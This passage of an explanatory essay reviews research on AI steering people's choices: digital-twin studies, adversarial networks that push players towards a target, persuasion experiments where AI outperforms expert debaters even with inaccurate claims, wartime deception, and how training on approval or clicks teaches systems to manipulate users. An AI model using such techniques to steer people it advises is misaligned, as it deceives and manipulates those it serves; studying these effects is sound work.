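Two studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses. In Zhang and Ma's *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. The twins were often too rational. Real people's estimates of the number of African countries shift when an experimenter first mentions a high or low figure, but the twins mostly gave the right answer, 54. Depending on the model, they reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects that experiments had found in the same people. The newest of three DeepSeek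 models reproduced 11 and the two older ones reproduced 7 each, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Neither having the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the answers. The models did worst with people whose personalities were unusual, often guessing something close to the average. The study used fairly old models, including GPT-4, so current ones might do better. A questionnaire is also a limited test of how well an AI can model the person it advises, since an AI that talks to someone every day sees how she responds to its answers.

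### Predicting the difference an answer makes

None of these results directly measures how well a system could steer people. To choose between two answers, a system only has to predict how their effects would differ, and much of what makes a life unpredictable would happen whichever answer it gave. Charles's mother could tell that sending him back upstairs would improve his grades, even though she couldn't have predicted them years ahead.

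An effect too small to help predict any individual's behaviour can still matter a great deal. A phrasing might raise each voter's chance of voting yes from 50% to 51%. If half the voters heard it, knowing which ones did would predict their votes with an R² of about 0.0001. But if one adviser used it with a million voters, "yes" would gain about 10,000 votes. If people decided independently, chance alone would typically move the total by only about 500. The adviser would need to know the phrasing's average effect, but nothing about any particular voter.

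Averages can be enough for steering one person too. If almost every official evacuates when she hears that a levee has broken, an adviser doesn't need a digital twin of this official to predict what she will do. The adviser needs to know her individually when people respond differently, as with the sceptic who clears only the first half of any list. The digital-twin results suggest that current models are poor at inferring such differences from questionnaires.

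A system can predict an outcome well without showing how to change it. Life2vec may correctly predict that someone is likely to die without identifying anything that would save them. Relatedly, Lundberg and colleagues advise policymakers to care less about accuracy and more about whether a prediction leads to better decisions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example of how forecasts can mislead people about cause and effect. If the Democrats win an election, a bad economy may be more likely the following year. But this could be because voters turned to them when the economy was already failing, in which case their victory didn't cause the problem. Zhang and Ma describe a similar difficulty with simulated people. If a model is told that somebody is 65, it may also simulate him as retired and in worse health, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of age.

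AI forecasters may also be worse at this kind of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Questions about causes are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. To get around this, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which it can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results. A company with millions of users can do something similar by giving different answers to similar people, but this reveals only effects that appear fairly soon and that somebody records.

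## Experiments that use a model of people to steer their choices

Several research groups have tested how far a computer can push people towards a choice that somebody else picked in advance. In some experiments, people click on squares to win a cent at a time while a program controls when they win. In others, they discuss politics with a chatbot. The programs usually have a moderate effect, and most of it seems to come from information about how people in general respond rather than from detailed information about the particular person.

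### Training one network against another

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game in which a player chooses 100 times between two squares and learns after each choice whether she has won a cent. The researchers pick one square as the target before the game starts, and a program tries to make her choose it as often as possible. Before each choice, the program decides which squares will pay if she picks them. It can't reward the target every time, because each square has to pay on exactly 25 of the 100 turns.

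To build the program, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small neural network, the learner model, on records of 484 people who had played the game with ordinary reward schedules. The learner model was trained to predict each player's next choice from her earlier choices and winnings. They froze it and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary scored a point whenever the learner model chose the target. Training the adversary took at least 100,000 steps, far more practice than human volunteers could have given it.

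Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues tried the adversary on 157 new people. As each person played, the learner model summarized their choices so far, and the adversary used that summary to place the next rewards. Repeated small corrections can hold a chaotic system in place in a similar way. The players chose the target 70% of the time on average. The researchers compared this with an assumed 50%, not with a group whose rewards were placed at random. Any slight preference for one side of the screen is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 percentage points.

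In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once players had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's compulsory rewards on turns when they were unlikely to choose that square, so they never saw them. Some simulated players tried the other square once, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

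These tactics depended on having a suitable model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula in which the learner keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Against the learner model trained on human data, this adversary got the target chosen only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on human data got the target chosen only 55.2% of the time, compared with over 73% for the one trained on Q-learners.

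### Inducing mistakes and winning trust

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, which made up 90% of the total, and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the current player was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. These players made 11.7 mistakes on average, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 in random order.

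The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when players were more likely to press the bar by mistake. It still spread them out, since players could have stayed alert through a short burst. The researchers recruited the adversary's group after the random-order group, so some of the difference between the groups may come from who took part.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to an adversary playing the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned some or none of the tripled amount. This time, Dezfouli and colleagues used one learner model, based on 232 people who had faced random repayments, to train two adversaries. They trained the first to earn as much as it could and the second to make both players' total earnings equal.

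Each adversary did what it was trained to do. The first, tested on 209 people, earned more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary. It often repaid generously in the early rounds, returning up to 75% when the investor had put in very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. If the investor put in 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20.

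The same knowledge of people therefore served both a greedy aim and a fair one. This supports LawZero's view that a system's ability to predict people is separate from how the system uses that ability. The knowledge didn't have to be elaborate, either. The learner model for the investment game had only three memory cells, according to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

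### A competition to steer people

Salespeople and politicians have long influenced choices with rules of thumb. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could do better. Entrants had to steer players in the same game of two squares, again with 25 rewards for each square. They could submit either a fixed schedule of rewards, used for every player, or a program that adapted to each player's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, but someone with an accurate model of the players could search for the best one on a computer.

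Dan and Loewenstein showed how much the model matters by simulating players who followed Q-learning exactly. They designed some schedules with the correct model of these players and others with CATIE, a rival model of human choice:

| How the designer placed the rewards | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other square's last | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, correct model | 64% |
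| Fixed schedule, wrong model | 53% |
| Adaptive schedule, correct model | 70% |
| Adaptive schedule, wrong model | 52% |

When the model was wrong, the designer would have done better to use the rule of thumb. Adapting to the player's choices didn't help, because the program drew the wrong conclusions from them.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. The best entry got them to choose the target 69.8% of the time, but its designers hadn't used a mathematical model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) explain in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that they relied on the idea that people like regularity. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, the idea came from testing earlier schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic.

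Their program, RaCaS, at first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when she commits to the target again. The program hides most of the other square's rewards on turns when she is following the pattern, and leaves any others until the end. The team entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result was probably not a fluke.

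RaCaS steered people about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did in a separate experiment. So a designer doesn't always need a detailed model of the recipient; one correct idea about people in general can be enough. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues don't know exactly why this idea worked. Players may have enjoyed predicting the rewards or feeling in control, or they may have disliked uncertainty.

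The players were trying to win as many rewards as possible, but following the pattern didn't help. Those who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, while the rest won 24.6. The steering also reinforced itself, because players who rarely tried the other square rarely found its rewards and so had even less reason to try it again. Similarly, an official who stopped consulting her own staff could lose the evidence that they were worth consulting.

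But each reward was worth only a cent, so the players who gave in to the pattern earned about three or four cents less than those who didn't. People with more at stake might have explored more or taken longer to decide, but neither study tested this.

### Arguing with a chatbot

An adviser can choose any words it likes, which gives it many more ways to influence people than the timing of rewards does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people were in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

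Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the proposals and spend about eight paid hours on research. A third group was made up of professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

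| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with control, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among participants who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments, so the result doesn't depend on a few poor human performers.

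The debaters' coaching took another eight hours. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

### More facts or better arguments

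The AI usually replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested the AI slowed to the debaters' speed and told to write messages of about the same length as theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

They think the ordinary AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a group's average number of claims predicted its average persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89. This figure describes group averages, not individual people's reactions. When they compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, the AI no longer had a clear advantage over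 people.

Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7. This suggests that the limits mainly took away information, though they also left the AI less room to explain.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The figures for coaching imply that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation after it, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made twelve. They may have chosen better claims, or judged better which ones would matter to the other person. If so, their skill helped, but not enough to make up for the ordinary AI's larger number of claims.

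The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate ones. An adviser that aimed to change people's minds could therefore do so with falsehoods, even without special insight into any individual. Since audiences would offer little protection, accuracy would depend largely on the people who build and deploy the system.

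### The gain from knowing the individual

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, found that personalising the conversation mattered less for persuasion than training a model to persuade or giving it better instructions. This suggests that steering does not depend mainly on understanding the particular person. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of information, which is why the later study used it to change people's opinions.

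The results from the slowed AI give some indirect support for this. The models understood people equally well at either speed, so if that understanding had been the main source of their lead, some of the lead should have remained when they were slowed. But a short message also gives a persuader less opportunity to use what it knows about someone, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The strategies people used support the same conclusion. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations changed minds no more than those in which the persuader relied on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies and described them afterwards. If some turned to values because facts weren't working, appeals to values would look less effective than they were.

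In the clicking game, a rough estimate is that adapting to the individual added 6 percentage points. The winning team's best fixed schedule, which treated all players alike, drew about 64% of choices to the target, roughly as good as the best fixed schedule in the competition. RaCaS drew about 70%. Chance is 50%, so the fixed schedule achieved about 14 of RaCaS's 20 points above chance without any information about the player. The comparison isn't exact, because RaCaS also offered a regular pattern that the fixed schedules lacked.

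Even the other six points may not come from knowing what somebody is like. An adaptive program can respond both to lasting differences between players, such as a habit of switching squares, and to what a player did in the last few turns. RaCaS applies the same rules to everyone and needs to know only the recent turns. Similarly, a good persuader can answer an objection that somebody has just raised in conversation without knowing her age, job or personality.

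Experiments with digital twins suggest that current models are bad at personalisation, which may be another reason its effects look weak. It might matter more for an assistant that had talked to someone every day for a year and seen which of its suggestions they followed.

A fairer test would give the same model accurate information about some people, a stranger's information in place of the person's own for others, and no information about the rest. The number and length of its messages would be the same for all three groups. The difference between the first two groups would measure the gain from knowing the person. Comparing only the first and third groups could mislead, since people might respond to a message that seems personal even if its details are wrong. The test would also have to last long enough for the model to learn from its mistakes.

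### Higher stakes and longer periods

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

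This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than trained professionals can. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is the sort of test they considered too easy. Nobody has tested whether the AI would keep its advantage if it asked for somebody's savings, or asked an official to open a dam.

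The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and got new ratings from 2,782 of those who had discussed policies. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

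A change that lasts an hour can still matter if somebody has to decide within the hour, as the official did before the hurricane. For slower decisions, it matters whether further conversations renew or strengthen the effect, which the experiments didn't test. People might also become more resistant after several attempts to persuade them. All the persuaders were strangers, so the results don't show whether an AI could be more persuasive than a friend or colleague the person already trusted, or what would happen if the person already trusted the AI.

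The investment game comes closest to steering over time, because the greedy adversary gave up money in early rounds to gain more later. But the game lasted only ten rounds, and the researchers had records of hundreds of people playing it from start to finish. An adviser guiding somebody's career would have to plan over years, usually without comparable records.

Its recipient model might also stop working as the steering took effect. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push people into situations that never arose in the ordinary games used to train the learner model, and the model's predictions may be poor there. They suggest retraining the model on what people did in those situations, and repeating this until the steering works. This is practical when a game takes a few minutes and thousands of people are willing to play, but much less practical for rare events such as evacuations.

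In all these experiments, researchers told the system which square, opinion or donation to aim for. The results therefore show what a system can do when given a target, but not how likely it is to develop one on its own.

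## Military deception and the doctrine of reflexive control

Like those experimenters, armies have long chosen a decision they want someone else to make and given him information that leads him to make it. Their targets have much more at stake than a cent or a £1 bonus and expect the enemy to try to deceive them. Military history therefore gives some idea of how far information can steer people who would resist if they knew they were being steered, although there are no control groups to show what they would have done otherwise.

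### Giving an opponent his reasons

From the early 1960s, Soviet researchers developed reflexive control, a theory of this kind of steering. Thomas (2004), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, quotes one of its founders, Vladimir Lefebvre, who described reflexive control as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another". The opponent makes the decision himself and thinks it serves his interests, but the controller chose it beforehand.

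To do this, the controller needs a picture of the opponent that includes the opponent's picture of him. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer writing in 1995, counted these layers of reasoning about the other side as degrees of reflex. Suppose a general can march along a northern road or a shorter southern one, and the enemy's only reserve is camped beside the northern road. If the general takes the southern road just because it is shorter, his degree of reflex is zero. If he considers the reserve but assumes it will stay where it is, his degree is one, and he still goes south. If he realises that the enemy expects him to take the shorter road and will move the reserve there, his degree is two, and he goes north.

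So far the general has only predicted the enemy. To control him, the general could let him capture a false scouting report that the enemy's reserve has already moved south. The enemy knows the reserve hasn't moved, but he concludes that the general believes it has and will march north to avoid it. He therefore leaves the reserve where it is, and the general goes south.

The general needs to be able to predict how the enemy will respond to the report, but he doesn't need the enemy to trust it. If there is a 70% chance that the enemy will believe it, the general can go south and avoid the reserve 70% of the time. If there is a 70% chance that the enemy will disbelieve it and move the reserve south, he can go north and do equally well. The report is useless only when he has no idea which response to expect.

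F. Chausov, a Russian naval captain, proposed measuring the risk of misjudging the enemy by comparing what a plan should achieve if the enemy responds as expected with the least it would achieve under any response. Leonenko advised studying the opponent's "filter", the ideas and experience he uses to separate true reports from false ones, and looking for its weakest point. Leonenko thought computers might make deception easier to detect, but might also be easier to fool than people because they lack human intuition.

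Major General M. D. Ionov, another Russian theorist, divided the techniques into four groups:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Put pressure on the enemy | Ultimatums, weapons tests, raising the alert level, showing mercy to an enemy's ally that stops fighting |
| Give a false picture of the situation | Dummy installations, feigned weakness, "losing" important documents |
| Influence how the enemy decides | Publishing a distorted doctrine, making preparations look routine, attacking key commanders |
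| Change how long he has to decide | Attacking unexpectedly, drawing his attention to a similar past conflict so that he acts hastily |

Some of these techniques work partly by force. An ultimatum backed by a real army changes the opponent's situation as well as his beliefs, so his surrender would be weak evidence of the power of information. A better test is a case in which the deceivers could change only the enemy's beliefs.

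### The decision the Allies wanted in 1944

Operation Fortitude, the deception plan for the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, comes close to this. Its southern half was meant to make Germany expect the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, further north-east along the French coast. The planners hoped to sustain this belief after the landings, so that the German Fifteenth Army would keep guarding that coast instead of reinforcing Normandy. It is usually easier to get commanders to continue what they are already doing than to bring about a new decision. Many different worries could have kept the Fifteenth Army in place, so the planners didn't have to predict exactly what any commander would think.

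They could also build on what the Germans already believed. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) reports that the German high command had decided in 1943 that the decisive landing would come in the Fifteenth Army's sector. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, expected it in the Pas-de-Calais. MI5, the British security service, says in *Agent GARBO* that Hitler had always thought Calais the likeliest place, but *Behind Enemy Plans* says that by early April 1944 he expected Normandy. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* adds that a German intelligence brief still expressed doubt about the invasion the day before it began.

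Germany's overestimate of the Allied armies was probably more useful to the Allied planners than any belief about a particular beach. In April and May, German intelligence credited the Allies with 75 to 90 divisions, a figure that Podliska and colleagues attribute to double agents and bureaucratic rivalry. A landing in Normandy would leave most of those divisions unused, so a German officer who knew exactly where the Allies had landed could still expect a bigger attack elsewhere.

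### One source posing as many

The planners invented an army group in Kent and Essex under George Patton, one of the Allies' best tank commanders. Their most valuable agent for reporting it to the Germans was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who had persuaded German intelligence to employ him as a spy so that he could work against Germany. MI5 codenamed him Garbo. By 1944 he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents, including a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh fascist. From January 1944 until the landings, Pujol's network and his German controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages.

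Each agent usually supplied only fragments, such as a sighting of a unit or a badge, and left German analysts to put them together. According to English Heritage, signallers from real Canadian forces in south-eastern England also sent dummy radio traffic, some of it relayed through tunnels under Dover Castle. The Germans could check Pujol's reports against this traffic or against other spies, but the Allies controlled the traffic and all the spies. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran the double agents, wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*). German intelligence was like the council whose ten advisers all copied one model, except that the Allies had chosen the error deliberately.

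Pujol gained the Germans' trust partly by sending them true reports that arrived too late to be useful. In 1942 he wrote a letter reporting a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage. It was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa, but MI5 timed it to arrive after them. His German controllers called his reports magnificent. He planned another late warning for Normandy, and told the German station in Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June. The message would have warned that the invasion force was leaving, but the German operator wasn't on air. Pujol complained bitterly, and his reputation with the Germans improved.

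In 1942, Pujol's German controllers told him to stop offering opinions and report only facts. By 1944 they were letting him decide which of their questions his agents should answer. The experiments with political chatbots left open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Pujol's case suggests that they can, at least when the recipient badly needs information and has nowhere else to get it.

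### Reading the enemy's reactions

The British could also see how well each lie was working, because they were reading Germany's encrypted radio messages. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, calls this a closed loop. The planners sent a story through an agent, watched it travel from Madrid to Berlin, and changed stories that the Germans didn't believe.

Pujol's early career shows how much this mattered. Before the British took him on, he was in Lisbon, writing fictional reports "from England" with the help of a guidebook. One described a nonexistent convoy leaving Liverpool for Malta. According to Tavares, the British learned from intercepted messages that German submarines were preparing to attack it. Pujol had no way of finding out that his report had this effect, but the British knew, and it helped convince them that he was worth employing.

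On the night of 8–9 June, Pujol sent a message arguing that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. It took just over two hours to transmit. The writer Joshua Levine, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, calls this dangerously long for any agent, since a real spy would have risked being located. The message also mentioned 75 divisions in England. News Sniffer reproduces a German message with the same figure, which British listeners intercepted on its way from Madrid to Berlin at about that time.

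An intercept could show that Berlin had received a story, and sometimes that commanders had acted on it, but not whether they would have done the same without it.

### What the German commanders did

*The Campaign in North-West Europe* (Army Headquarters Historical Section, 1986), a preliminary Canadian account based mainly on German wartime records, follows the German side almost day by day. On 7 June, German army intelligence was already citing reports that more major landings would follow. On 8 June, it noted that none of the forces in south-eastern England had appeared in Normandy, and inferred that the Allies were saving them for somewhere else. It also mentioned Allied radio warnings telling fishermen from Norway to Belgium to return to harbour.

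By 9 June, Rundstedt was certain that a major landing would hit the Belgian coast the next day, though Admiral Theodor Krancke, the naval commander in the west, wrote that he was "unable to share this belief". German intelligence therefore expected a second landing before Pujol sent his long message, which MI5 calls perhaps his most important, so the message can only have strengthened an existing belief. It made little difference to the planners that Rundstedt expected Belgium rather than Calais, because the same German army guarded both places.

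No second landing came on 10 June, but the Germans still expected one, since one could still come later. In mid-June, that expectation was preventing large withdrawals from the Fifteenth Army. On 19 June, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, whose army group included Normandy and the Fifteenth Army, was still worried about a second landing, and the army group was still worried on 10 July. On 20 July, Rundstedt's successor, Günther von Kluge, concluded that Germany had too many troops on quiet fronts and too few in Normandy. A week later, the Germans no longer expected a second landing, and the Fifteenth Army's infantry began to leave for Normandy.

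These dates don't fit MI5's statement that two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed in the Pas-de-Calais throughout July and August. Some of the Fifteenth Army had moved even earlier, when parts of its 346th Infantry Division crossed the Seine towards the fighting on the morning after the landings. Rommel briefly objected to sending the rest because he feared that paratroopers might land in the gap, but he changed his mind. The deception seems to have delayed a large transfer by several weeks rather than kept the whole army in place.

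### How much the deception changed

Operation Fortitude's effect depends on how much it added to German fear of a second landing, how many troops that fear kept away from Normandy, and how much those troops would have changed the battle.

The evidence is strongest for the middle step, because the commanders' own records connect their fear of another landing to their decisions about the Fifteenth Army. The first step is harder to judge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, Rundstedt cited Pujol's reports in accounts of his meetings with Hitler's senior military aide. But Rundstedt had other reasons to expect another landing, and he might have kept some troops near Calais even without those reports.

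Historians disagree most about the last step, whether the deception changed the invasion's outcome. MI5 quotes the British official history of wartime intelligence as saying that the missing divisions "really might have tipped the balance". DiscountMags' *D-Day Deception*, a bookseller's summary of a book by the historian Barbier, gives her view that the deception was well carried out but had only a minimal effect on the outcome.

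Germany had other problems. Rommel wanted the tanks near the beaches, while Rundstedt wanted them further back, out of range of naval guns. The high command split the divisions between them. Before dawn on 6 June, Rundstedt's chief of staff asked for permission to use the armoured reserves if necessary but didn't get it. The navy hadn't sent out patrol boats that night because it thought the weather was unsuitable. Podliska and colleagues mostly blame Krancke and the air commander, Hugo Sperrle, for the defeat on 6 June, although Krancke was right to doubt that a second landing would follow.

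Air attacks also slowed troops who had orders to move. The commander of one armoured division spent eight hours travelling to a headquarters near Caen, four of them in a ditch. His division was supposed to attack on 7 June but could not assemble in time to attack as a single force. Divisions from the Fifteenth Army would have faced the same air attacks, so they might have arrived late and in pieces even if Rundstedt had sent them on the first day. Fortitude probably gave the Allies valuable time, but it is much less clear that they would have lost without it.

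### Why successful deceptions are easy to find

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) compared many twentieth-century battles and found that attackers who used deception usually achieved surprise. Comparing many battles can show how often deception works, which one famous operation can't, but it may still make deception seem more effective than it is. Attackers with good intelligence and plenty of time to plan are more likely to attempt a deception, and also more likely to surprise the enemy without one.

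The historical record can add a second bias. Suppose armies attempt 200 deceptions and half of them work. If historians learn of 90 of the successes but only 20 of the failures, because a failed trick that nobody noticed leaves few traces, the recorded success rate will be 82%. The record could also understate the success rate, since the victims of a perfect deception might never discover it.

The Allies had failures too. In 1943, Operation Cockade threatened landings in western Europe to keep German forces there. One part of it, Operation Starkey, sent ships towards the French coast to try to draw the German air force into a battle. The Germans barely reacted, even though Pujol's network had convinced them that one British armoured division was a likely invasion force. A deceiver who measured only belief would have counted this as a success.

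In *Second World War Deception*, Bacon uses six Allied operations, including Cockade, to explain why Allied deception was so successful. Comparing successes and failures is a sensible way to look for causes, but six cases from the winning side are too few to separate good technique from other advantages. Cockade failed in 1943 even though the Allies could already read German messages and control Germany's spies, so these advantages didn't guarantee that a deception would work.

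### A doctrine or a label

The evidence for reflexive control as a distinct method is much weaker than the evidence for Fortitude. Fortitude would fit the theory well, but its planners finished long before Lefebvre developed the theory. Leonenko accepted that armies had used reflexive control intuitively before anyone named it. But if the term covers nearly every successful trick, those successes don't show that studying the theory helps.

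Thomas's examples have this problem. In 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the Russian parliament building. According to Thomas, the security services let protesters capture a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation between two officers about storming the building. Within minutes, the leaders inside appeared on the balcony and told the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. The account may be accurate, but Thomas heard it from an Interior Ministry lieutenant. It also doesn't show that the leaders would have acted differently without the broadcast, or that anyone had predicted an attack on the television station.

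Thomas also reports that some Russians regard America's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control, because it led the Soviet Union to spend money it couldn't afford. But the overspending doesn't show that the programme was intended to cause it. By the test for intention, it was intended to do so only if its planners would have been less willing to pursue it had the Soviet Union been certain to overspend anyway.

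A third example is even less convincing. After an explosion killed people in a Sarajevo market in 1995, a Russian colonel called it an excellent case of reflexive control, but didn't rule out that Serbs had caused it. If he didn't know who was responsible, he couldn't know what decision they wanted to prompt. A United Nations tribunal later attributed the shelling to Bosnian Serb forces.

More recent writers have applied the term just as widely. King, in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, finds it in conflicts from the Second Chechen War to Russian interference in the 2016 American election. *Reflexive control*, an encyclopedia article, notes that some publications have criticised the theory's practical claims and critics have called it pseudoscientific.

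The war in Ukraine shows why claims of reflexive control are hard to test. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Audioboom's *#Ukraine* (2022) described reflexive control as Russia's weapon. If the aim was to make Ukraine's government surrender, it had failed, because the government chose to fight. The targets may instead have been Western leaders, and Russia's threats may have made them slower to send weapons, but they also had their own reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power. To credit reflexive control with the delay, we would need Russian plans that named the delay as a goal, and records showing that the leaders would have sent the weapons sooner without the threats.

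## How training on outcomes teaches a system to steer

The planners of Operation Fortitude began with a decision they wanted the enemy to make, but an AI system can learn to steer people even if nobody has chosen a decision for them. This can happen whenever its developers reward it for what people do after reading its answers, such as clicking, buying or giving a thumbs-up.

### How a small difference in approval grows

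Suppose the storm adviser can word the same forecast in two ways. The plain version gives only the expected height of the water, while the hopeful version adds that there is still time to save everyone. Officials mark the plain version as helpful 50% of the time and the hopeful version 55% of the time. The adviser starts by using both equally often. After each round, its makers update the weight of each version:

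**new weight = old weight × e^(*η* × approval rate)**

Here *η* is the step size, which we can set to 1. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour of the hopeful version by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and the increases compound:

| Rounds of training | Odds for the hopeful version | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 50 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 100 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

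Nobody told the adviser to influence officials, and the formula contains no model of an official. It gives the same result whether officials approve because they find the hopeful version clearer or because they just like hearing it. If the makers had scored the adviser on the height of the water instead, both versions would have received the same score and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1.

This counts as steering, because the adviser would not have learned to use hopeful wording if officials had liked both versions equally. But like the thermostat whose heater was rewired, the finished adviser wouldn't adapt if officials later grew tired of that wording. Real training adjusts a large network using noisy samples, so the odds wouldn't grow this smoothly. A network can also learn to use different wording with different people, which these two weights can't do.

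### Learners that change their own data

A recommender scored on predicting clicks, like a forecaster scored on accuracy, can improve its score by making people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives later.

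Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a program predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training, which only reduces the current error, almost never led the program to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often ended up guessing above 0.5. The scoring rule was the same, but copying the best performers favoured programs that had made their own task easier.

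Rewarding only immediate results doesn't reliably prevent this. In another test, cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point on the current turn but raised it by a whole point on the next. A program that maximizes only its current turn's score should never cooperate. But Q-learning, set up to value only the current turn, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any copying of the best performers. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when its score was higher anyway, and this led it to overestimate the reward for cooperating.

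Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Users who disliked its recommendations came back less often, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so it shows how selection can speed up such a change but doesn't measure how large the change is in real life.

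### Recommenders that polarise their users

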